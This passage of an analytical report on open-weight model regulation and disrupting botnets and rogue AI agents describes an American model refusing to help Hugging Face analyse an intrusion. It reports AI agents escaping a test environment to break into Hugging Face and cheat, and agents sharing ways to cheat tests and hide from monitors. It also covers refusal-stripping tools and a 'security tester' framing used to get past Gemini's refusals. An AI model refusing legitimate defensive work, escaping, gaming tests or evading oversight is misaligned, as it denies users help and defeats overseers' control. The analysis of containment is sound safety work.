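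| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered | Removal duty in force since May 2026 |

These laws don't apply equally everywhere. The British Act also covers what British citizens and companies do abroad, but a foreign hub with no staff or property in Britain could ignore a British complaint. An operator can also easily spread itself across jurisdictions, as the undressing site did with company registrations in England and Belize. A common prohibition would help, and child abuse imagery is its most likely subject because nearly every country already bans it. But bans did not get such images removed quickly in 2007, when reports had to pass through several national agencies.

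### Hugging Face's own rules

When no law covers a model, the hub's own rules decide whether it stays. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, relied on those rules in a letter she alone signed and sent to Hugging Face on July 30, 2026. She pointed out that Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, and asked how it had enforced those policies.

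Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces it had found that could make such images, how many it had removed and how a victim could report one. She also challenged the company's reported statement that it could not filter requests or check results across the whole platform, and asked whether it had ever tried. Hugging Face had reportedly admitted to a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use. Hassan set a deadline of August 20, but a single senator cannot compel an answer, and it is unclear whether the company gave one.

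A hub that relies on its own rules can also apply them unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an older case, in which Hugging Face removed several user-uploaded models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. The case came to light weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. A co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind one of the removed models, and that Hugging Face's rules forbade impersonation without consent. Models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

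Both reasons would seem to apply equally to Biden. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports, so somebody may have complained about the Xi models and not the others. But the people who lost their models had no court to apply the same test to both presidents, as they might have had if the models had been removed under a law. Judges can make mistakes too, especially when they hear from only one side, as the No-IP seizure shows.

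### Washington's options for Chinese models

The broadest proposals in 2026 targeted models because of where they came from. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of placing Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations.

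By mid-October the U.S. government had not blacklisted developers over distillation or banned Chinese models in general, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). It had focused on its own computers. The Select Committee on the CCP, in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), welcomed an October order that banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would also stop the government from buying software built on certain foreign models.

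A Senate defence bill would also cover derivatives of Chinese models, defined as models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That includes almost everything redistributors do, but applying the definition would require knowing a model's ancestry. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, warned that companies can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees recalled that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment in American phone networks. Renamed models would be much harder for inspectors to find than radios on phone masts.

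The Commerce Department could go further and use its powers over foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, according to Just Security, which cites the department's 2024 ban on products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. That ban is a weaker precedent for models that people have already copied. Antivirus software needs constant updates, so cutting them off makes existing copies steadily less useful, whereas a downloaded model needs no updates. The same article acknowledges that downloaded weights "cannot be recalled by a prohibition".

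A hosting ban would mainly affect very large models such as Kimi K3, and some customers would move to providers abroad. The government has much more power over a model whose weights the developer never published. In June 2026 it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Anthropic controlled access to both models, so it could comply.

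### Beijing can stop the next release

China's government, by contrast, can stop its own companies from publishing new weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from the release of Kimi K3 and its predecessors that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. He argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

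In July officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover installing restricted models on servers abroad, but not access through a website or app. The ministry cited the misuse of AI to write malicious software as one reason. It also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and immediately began requiring companies to register certain transfers. By October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

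Beijing's proposed rules on AI exports expressly exclude technology already made public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules, whose public consultation closed on November 15, would therefore regulate new models without trying to recall old ones. They would have more effect as people looked for better models.

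### An attack that American models would not analyse

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems and carried out tens of thousands of actions. The agents were OpenAI models whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off to measure their hacking ability. They had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face first tried to use a leading American model to help analyse the intrusion. This meant sending it real attack commands and malicious code, which the model's guardrails blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own hardware. AI agents using the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out the order of the attack and listed the passwords and keys the attack had touched. Hugging Face said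 this took hours instead of the usual days, and none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, but the practical problem was real. The case also shows the limits of export blacklists. Z.ai is another name for Zhipu, which was already on the Entity List. The listing restricts what Americans can sell to Zhipu, but it did not stop an American company from using Zhipu's model.

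Nothing suggests that GLM 5.2 was a stripped model, so the case does not show that defenders need stripped models. Hugging Face could still have used GLM 5.2 for its defence under a rule that removed only stripped derivatives, but not under a general ban on Chinese models that covered companies running them in-house. American developers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions, although a small company might not have that access when an attack begins.

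### Conduct or code

Supporters of open models argue that the law should punish harmful uses of a model rather than restrict the file itself. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and investor writing for the Atlantic Council, summarizes this position as "regulate conduct, not code". He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He compares proposals for a ban with the US government's alarm over strong encryption in the 1990s, which ended without an outright ban on a technology that much of the internet now depends on.

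A ban would hurt many people who have done nothing wrong. In a letter of July 22, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. These companies have an obvious interest in cheap models, but a ban would cost them money immediately, while a criminal with a copy could keep using it. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found could also serve legitimate purposes, so even a ban on only stripped models would block some harmless work.

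The argument for punishing conduct depends on someone detecting it, but victims may never learn that a model on someone's laptop was responsible. The House committees also warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and reported that the model rivalled Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. They cited press reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese hacking tool to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. If models can do that much damage, governments need to act before a crime is committed.

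MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. He proposes that all powerful models undergo safety reviews and that governments ban those that fail. Model hubs and large cloud companies are subject to American law, so a banned model would become as awkward to obtain as stolen credit cards. Ordinary companies would not use it, and most casual users would give up. He notes that criminals also ignore laws against guns and child abuse images, yet few people want those laws repealed. He accepts that services outside American jurisdiction would be the main gap and wants China's cooperation to close it.

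The comparison with guns is weaker for small models that people have already saved, since nobody can copy a gun for free. The harm a ban does also depends on how narrowly lawmakers can define what they are banning. Almost nobody has a lawful use for a model adapted to produce child abuse images, and the British Act protects the investigators who do. Banning such a model is therefore worthwhile even if police seldom find one. A general language model without refusals is a harder case, because the same file can help a criminal write malware and a security team understand it. Banning every model from one country would harm legitimate users most, and it would not cover a modified American model with its refusals removed.

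## Is it cheaper to copy or to disrupt?

A ban on a harmful model affects lawful users from the first day. Its effect on criminals depends on how quickly they can replace what defenders remove. If a service stays up for an average time D before each takedown and takes an average time R to return, it is available for D/(D+R) of the time.

The two waves of seizures against DDoS-for-hire websites came 142 days apart, and half of the sites that returned after the first wave were back within 19 hours. With D at 142 days and R at 19 hours, a returning site was available about 99.4% of the time. R should be the average return time, but 19 hours is the median, and a few slow sites could raise the average a lot. Even with an average of ten days, returning sites would be up 93% of the time.

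Frequent takedowns achieve more when rebuilding is slow. If a host removes a server after seven days and the criminal rebuilds it in one day, the server is up 87.5% of the time. If the criminal can rebuild it in an hour, the figure rises to 99.4%, the same as for a website that police seize every five months. To bring it back to 87.5%, the host would have to remove each server after seven hours. Uptime depends only on the ratio of D, the time before removal, to R, the time to rebuild, so when criminals rebuild 24 times faster, defenders have to act 24 times faster to keep uptime the same. The companies that pursue cracked Cobalt Strike servers worked for two years, much of it on automation, to bring their average time to removal in the United States below a week.

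### Customers who do not come back

The seized websites lost more business from reduced traffic than from downtime. Vu and colleagues estimated that the replacement sites drew 80–90% less traffic than the originals. If visits are a fair guide to sales, even an 80% drop left a returning site with about a fifth of its former business. Being offline 0.6% of the time would alone have reduced its business by about 0.6%.

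This assumes that visitors stayed away for all 142 days. If they had all come back after two weeks, the site would still have missed about 11 days' worth of visits, 14 times what it lost in 19 hours offline. Operators giving up also reduced availability more than downtime did. Average availability was about 52% when the 23 of 48 sites that never returned are included.

A person with a copy of the model on disk can always use it, but a seller of access to the same model has to win customers back after every takedown. Prices can also be low. Venice.ai, which openly sells access to models that don't refuse requests, charged 20 cents per million input tokens for one of them, according to 10a Labs. A seller needs a great many users at that price.

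Any single copy on a public hub can be taken down, but each extra copy makes the model harder to remove. Suppose takedowns keep every copy offline half the time. If the copies go down independently, at least one of three is online 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), and at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. Hubs could break that independence by removing all the copies at once, much as British internet providers blocked dozens of pirate sites together.

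### A botnet in five kilobytes of text

AI agents can shorten R. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, obtained more than 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model write code and run commands. The logs cover a month starting March 19, 2026.

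Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun blocking connections from the infected computers, so on March 23 he decided to move to a new command server. He had the AI summarise the old set-up, then gave it one instruction, to study the migration. Six minutes later the new server was running, and the AI had fixed two errors without his help. But the infected computers didn't appear on it, because Cloudflare was dividing their traffic between the old server and the new one. After he came back from a break, the AI worked this out and told him to shut down the old server. All the computers were back two hours and 40 minutes after he started.

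The whole set-up fitted into three text files totalling about five kilobytes, or four printed pages. The first told the AI that its user was an authorised security tester, the second explained how the botnet worked, and the third gave six steps for restoring it on a new server. Anyone could post those files on a forum, and a buyer would need no training from the seller.

TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could write the code within a day. If hosts removed the server after every seven days online, a developer who needed the full day would keep it up 87.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the criminal with his AI agent.

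The comparison overstates how much the AI would help after a takedown, because this was a planned move. The criminal apparently still controlled the address that the infected computers contacted, so those computers could find the new server. If police had seized that address as well, the three files would have restored the server but not its link to the clinic, and he would have had to infect the computers again. He also depended on Google, which could have closed his account. When he asked for a program that would spread across a network by itself, the AI refused, and he generally moved on to something else when he couldn't get around a refusal. If he had run a model with its safeguards removed on his own hardware, he would have faced neither the refusals nor the risk of losing his account.

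AI may have the biggest effect on criminals who would otherwise quit. A DDoS-for-hire site that cut the time it takes to come back online from 19 hours to one would gain only about half a percentage point of availability, while an operator who would never have rebuilt without help would go from zero availability to nearly 100%.

### Cheap models and routine attacks

Attackers also pay less for the AI itself. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, the Chinese tool that attackers had used against South Korean banks. ARTEX connects to almost any language model and lets it carry out a break-in with little human help. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the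 FBI analysed, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI put this down to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when an attacker describes the work as a security test.

Eleven days later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the lower costs to free hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. American officials have seen the same trend, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to numerous attacks that used automated AI tools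 (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of running open-weight and closed models on short hacking tasks. The institute gave models 70 tasks and compared costs on those that both models in a pair solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28 a task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model that performed about as well overall, cost $12.50. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The savings apply mainly to simple work, because DeepSeek's model did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model on a simulated attack with 32 steps.

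In July, a security expert told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models took expertise and computing power to run. The FBI's November analysis suggests the opposite, but it covers only people who use ARTEX, and they may not run the models themselves either. Greig reports that Amazon found groups that stole keys to commercial AI services and used them to pay for the AI that hunted for more keys. A supplier can cut off these attackers by canceling the key, but it can't cut off attackers who have the weights and enough hardware to run them.

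### What each step costs

The table gives the costs for a model from training to removal. The training cost comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, and the figure of a few thousand dollars comes from the US House committees' warning about Zhipu's newest model. The cost of removing a labelled copy is an assumption, based on ten minutes of a moderator's time at $30 an hour.

| Step | Cost | Who can do it |
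|---|---|---|
| Train a leading base model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A few companies |
| Remove its refusals | From little more than electricity for a small model to a few thousand dollars for a very large one | Anyone with the hardware and a free program |
| Copy a model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits | About five minutes on a 100-megabit connection | Anyone |
| Remove one labelled copy from a hub | About $5 | The hub |
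| Remove one private copy | A police investigation and a warrant | Police, if they can identify the owner |

The second step, removing refusals, became much easier in late 2025. It had required a working knowledge of how a language model represents refusals internally, or the skill to retrain the model. A free program called Heretic made it possible with one typed command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new models with refusals removed per month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after.

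Heretic explains only part of the rise. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, so people using other methods were making roughly 155 a month, about 75% more than the earlier average. Output may already have been growing, which a single average for 22 months would hide. The earlier average is probably also too low, because it leaves out models that disappeared before 10a Labs collected its data. But Heretic's users were more likely to keep publishing models. About half published only one, compared with 69–75% of those who used retraining.

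At $5 a copy, Hugging Face could afford to delete every model that advertises its lack of safeguards. Uploads of all the kinds that 10a Labs tracked, including compressed copies, peaked at 1,077 a month in early 2026. Removing that many at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job, and cost about $5,400.

The $5 figure would not last, because it depends on uploaders labeling their models honestly. If Hugging Face began deleting stripped models, their makers would have a reason to disguise them, as people did when they re-uploaded models that Civitai had banned. Moderators would then have to test models instead of reading their descriptions, and decide what to do with the many stripped models that have legitimate uses, while uploaders can automate all of their work.

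Defenders have the advantage before a model is released. Only a few companies can train a leading model, and each holds a single set of weights, so one decision covers every future copy. The company can test the model, withhold it or offer it only through a service the company monitors. The advantage is temporary because somebody else may publish a comparable model. On hacking tasks, the best open models that AISI tested in mid-2026 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025.

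### Things that take months to rebuild

After a model is released, defenders do best against things that criminals can't replace quickly. Police in several countries have jointly run Operation Endgame since 2024, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, lists how long some of its targets stayed down. The SystemBC malware reappeared within three months and DanaBot within six. Police took down Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, in May 2024. It was back by October, and police targeted it again in May 2025, so it was up for about seven months of that year, or 58%. One operation a year reduced Bumblebee's availability far more than two in five months reduced that of the DDoS sellers that came back.

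The next table applies the formula to several targets as if defenders let each run for 30 days before every takedown.

| Target | Time to replace it | Share of time available |
|---|---|---|
| Command server, with an AI agent's help | 2 hours 40 minutes | 99.6% |
| DDoS-for-hire website | 19 hours | 97% |
| Account for taking card payments | At least 5 days | At most 86% |
| SystemBC | Up to 3 months | At least 25% |
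| Bumblebee | Up to 5 months | At least 17% |

Malware networks presumably take longer because their operators have to infect victims again, and arrests or fear of arrest may add to the delay. An AI agent can write a server program in minutes, but it can't speed up a bank's approval of an account or restore a seller's reputation. If AI agents get better at breaking into computers, the last two rows could look more like the first.

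Uren compares the police campaign to mowing a lawn, since the grass always grows back. He is more pessimistic about AI models and calls keeping dangerous ones from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should focus on securing computer systems. He cites a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. He thinks a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work. This is a good argument against relying on guardrails to prevent routine hacking, but it applies less well to a model so large that only a data centre can run it.

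### Would automated takedowns be fast enough?

Defenders could also automate, and a program that found and reported copies around the clock would shorten D. No one seems to have published a test of this against copied models. The closest case is what happened to ARTEX, which is ordinary software that directs a model.

ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, 2026. Somebody published an English translation there the same day, and other users had copied it more than 6,900 times by November 24. The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

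The removal probably didn't cause this growth. ARTEX had been public only since August, and news of the attacks drew attention to it. Intezer counted IP addresses, so a panel that moved to a new address appears twice in its total, and many panels belong to researchers and security testers. In *ARTEX*, an analysis for Censys, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 machines with exposed panels in early November. Even that lower number shows that the tool was still easy to get a month after its developer withdrew it.

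The panels are a better target for automation than the code. Every version displays the same small icon in the browser, and about three-quarters of the panels use the same port, so a program can find them. Between 900 and 1,300 new panels appeared each week after the removal, more than the 690 addresses police reported during their week of action against Cobalt Strike, but software could send the notices.

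It is difficult to remove panels quickly enough. The median panel stayed reachable for eight days. If hosts removed every panel after one day and the operator needed an hour to set up another, the service would still be up 96% of the time. Removal after an hour would cut that to 50%. But analysts at the security company ReversingLabs found that ARTEX's agents replaced blocked IP addresses within minutes. If an operator needs ten minutes to set up a new panel, removal after an hour leaves the service up 86% of the time.

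Hosts that act within minutes have no time to check whether a panel belongs to a criminal or to a company testing its own defences. Addresses are also unreliable evidence. On December 5 the FBI published 102 addresses linked to AI-driven attacks, but warned that cloud providers reassign them and that organisations should check before blocking any (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). An attacker loses almost nothing when an automated attempt fails, while a host that acts on a wrong notice cuts off a paying customer. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The FBI still wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating machines, and to have staff review the result afterwards, but only inside their own networks,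 where a mistake mostly affects the organisation that made it.

Automated deletion would have to be even faster. On May 12, 2026, someone published the source code of a malware framework on GitHub, which apparently removed it soon afterwards. Several users had already copied it, and so had Datadog Security Labs, which analysed the code. If people download a new file at random times, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that nobody has it after *t* hours is e<sup>−6t</sup>, which is about 90% after one minute and 0.25% after an hour. A hub can prevent this by checking each upload before publishing it, but only if it recognises the file. Someone who has just run Heretic on a new model is uploading weights whose fingerprint isn't on any list.

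## Would botnet methods work against AI agents that run on many machines?

A copied model is most like a botnet when many copies work as agents on rented or hijacked computers. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A criminal might direct a group of agents, or the agents might keep running after the people who started them lose control. In both cases, the agents use machines and networks owned by other people or companies, who may be able to stop them.

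### What the agents need

Each agent needs a computer, a model to decide what to do next and, for most tasks, a network connection. Agents on rented computers also need money, and agents that divide up work need a way to exchange messages. The table shows how the main methods for disrupting botnets could affect each of these needs except the model.

| Need | Seizure or shutdown | Sinkholing | Clean-up |
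|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | Works if the host can tell which customer runs the agents | No effect | The host can delete the files when it closes the account |
| Hijacked computers | Impractical, because they belong to victims | Finds only machines that contact an address defenders control | Works on each machine that somebody finds and repairs |
| Network access | An internet provider can disconnect a known machine | No effect on ordinary connections | No effect |
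| Money | Payment companies and police can freeze accounts, but cryptocurrency is harder to reach | No effect | No effect |
| Coordination | Works until the agents find another channel | Works if the agents look for messages at a fixed address | Removes one participant at a time |

Hosting companies have the most power over agents that run very large models. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 data-centre chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, one running copy costs about $860 a day, or $315,000 a year. Many agents can share that copy, but they still need a steady income and a hosting company willing to take their money. A model with eight billion weights runs on a hijacked laptop for free, but it makes a much less capable agent.

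### Agents that use a company's model

The program that runs an agent can be tiny if the model runs in a company's data centre. The company can then close an account and stop every agent that uses it, wherever those agents are running. Google could have in this way cut off the criminal who ran a dental clinic botnet through Gemini.

Two incidents involving OpenAI's own agents suggest that cutting off the model works better than cutting off the channel they communicate through. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on how to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June 2026, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup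 page.

The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who uncovered the episode, concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. They inferred this from the timing, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Their conclusion is consistent with the fact that the agents ran on a model OpenAI controlled.

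Coordination mattered more in the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a hard hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into a hierarchy. When the agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

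Defenders who took over such a board could read the messages, much as a sinkhole records requests, and could stop the agents from dividing up the work. This would not necessarily stop the agents themselves, because each of OpenAI's agents had started with its own copy of the task and could presumably have kept working on it alone.

If a company cuts off an agent's access to its model, the agent can also look for another one. It might hold accounts with several companies or use stolen keys. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models to hijack for a cryptomining operation, which used other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. Agents could try the 16,000 open Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found on a single day, though most held small models.

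### Agents that carry their own weights

An agent with its own copy of the weights does not depend on a model hosted by a company, and it may not depend on an operator either. Sinkholes worked against Conficker and Sality because the infected machines checked for instructions. An agent that already has a task and a model to work out the next step does not need instructions. It may use the internet constantly, to rent servers or send scam emails, but none of those connections leads to a command server that a sinkhole could replace. Defenders would have to recognise each agent by its behaviour.

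Agents that cooperate can pool discoveries and split large jobs, which makes them more capable than agents that work alone. Cooperation also makes them easier to trace, because one shared server, payment account or message board can lead investigators to the rest of the group.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, worries about agents that obtain their own hardware. "They can't unplug you," he told the Associated Press, referring to the developer, in this case OpenAI, in a story ABC News ran as *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The company that owns the hardware could still switch it off, but it would first have to discover that one of its customers was an AI agent or had unknowingly been paying for one.

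In a November 2024 analysis, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale once they have their own weights. The agents could earn money through online crime and get chips through intermediaries, which would weaken any identity checks by sellers. METR doubted that authorities could shut them all down, because the agents could spread over many small, hidden clusters of computers, and finding one would not expose the others.

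Dispersal makes it hard to find every cluster. If there are 100 clusters and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each one, they will miss five on average, and their chance of finding all 100 is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The 0.6% figure assumes that the clusters are found independently. If they all ran the same unusual software, one good clue could expose most of them, as the shared browser icon did for ARTEX's control panels.

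However, the authorities could shrink the group without finding every cluster at once, as long as they removed copies faster than new ones appeared. If each copy sets up another every ten days on average, and defenders remove each copy after eight, the group shrinks by about 2.5% a day and halves every four weeks. If each copy needs only seven days to set up another, the group doubles in less than six weeks. These averages make the defenders' task look easier than it would be, because the copies that last longest will be on machines whose owners ignore complaints or in countries that don't cooperate.

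A model's weights can also be split across many machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that hides parts of its weights on many consumer devices and starts up again once a crisis seems to be over. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this would be very slow. Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes would fill the memory of 88 computers with 16 gigabytes each. If passing data from one computer to the next takes 30 milliseconds, each token takes about 2.6 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes 44 minutes. If each computer is online 99% of the time, all 88 are online together only 41% of the time. The system would therefore need spare copies of every part. Without them, cleaning even a few machines could stop it.

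### What has been learned since 2024

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, showed that AI models could copy themselves to other computers without human help in tests. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, objected that the test environments were "like soft jelly" compared with real networks, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The tests therefore show that models can copy themselves, but they provide little evidence about how long a copy would survive on a monitored network.

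In the OpenAI incidents, agents on real networks found one another, set up a channel and replaced it when moderators took it down, all without a person telling them to. But these agents depended on OpenAI's model, so the incidents do not test METR's argument about agents that carry their own weights.

METR has since run a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" by agents inside AI companies, working with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Agents that run without permission on a developer's own computers are easier to deal with, because the developer owns the machines, the network and the records of what the agents did. If the agents copy their weights to outside computers, the developer loses most of that control.

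### Shutting down the internet, and other extreme measures

Governments might consider drastic measures if agents had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examined three such measures and found none reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. An explosion at 400 kilometres would have a line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering all of it would take more than 30 explosions. The pulses would also damage power grids that hospitals and water systems need, and some computers would probably survive.

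Another option is to shut down the global internet. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considered a complete shutdown particularly difficult. The thousands of companies and governments that run the internet's networks would all have to act. Agents that carry their own copy of the model weights could keep running on disconnected machines, though they could no longer spread or reach new targets.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI against the agents. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete them, while "digital vermin" would multiply quickly and compete with them for computing power. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the agents it was hunting, which could leave governments with two systems they do not control. Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Nobody has tested either idea at this scale.

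### A rehearsal with American officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025. In each, at least ten people played the president's national security advisers. Some of the players were current or former officials. In the scenario, they first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

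Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. The scenario had told them that the agents were already everywhere, so they were judging a very bad case, not testing any method. Their disagreement is more informative. If the agents had acted on their own, players wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. The government could hardly do both, so it would need to know who was responsible before taking the most effective steps.

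Police usually have less urgent need to know who runs a botnet, because cutting off the command server helps no matter who the operator is. The players also found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services.

They doubted that the American government could shut down selected machines quickly, and wanted arrangements with the companies that make and run them. Botnet investigators already do this on a small scale by sending hosting companies lists of addresses to shut down. Such a list would help against AI agents only if someone had first identified the addresses the agents were using.

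### Containment first, then removal

Gruetzemacher proposes a two-stage framework for responding to incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. The first stage, containment, stops the systems from operating freely by targeting what they depend on, including data centres, networks and electricity. The second stage, neutralisation, removes the threat. It has to happen before anyone lifts containment, or the systems can start again.

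Sinkholes contained the Conficker worm but did not remove it, so defenders had to keep control of its domain names for years. A contained group of AI agents would be harder to leave alone because, unlike a worm abandoned by its author, the agents could look for a way out.

The framework has three classes of containment. The severity of the incident determines the class, and more severe incidents call for costlier measures:

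| Class | Typical measures | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, up to one data centre | Small |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks | Severe, through lost services and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity or production on a wide scale | Catastrophic, perhaps for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher argues that a government should move to a higher class only when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the measures would cause. Under the framework, if several AI systems are driving one another out of control by accident, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them, much as exchanges halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If a system is deliberately resisting its operators, governments should escalate in steps, holding each one until they have checked that it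 worked.

One of its scenarios closely matches this case. Many agents of modest ability run on cloud servers and consumer devices, copy themselves, and adapt to evade defenders. Together they are hard to eradicate. Class 1 measures work only if the agents depend on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that agents on consumer devices may not. The best time to act is soon after a system escapes, while it still depends on computers that investigators can identify.

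Botnet operations fall between Class 0 and Class 1. They reach machines in many countries without shutting down any infrastructure, so they are much less disruptive than the drastic options. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework leaves out how to detect the agents and how countries would cooperate. A botnet-style operation would need these two things most, since the agents would not connect to a sinkhole.

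### Which doubts rest on evidence?

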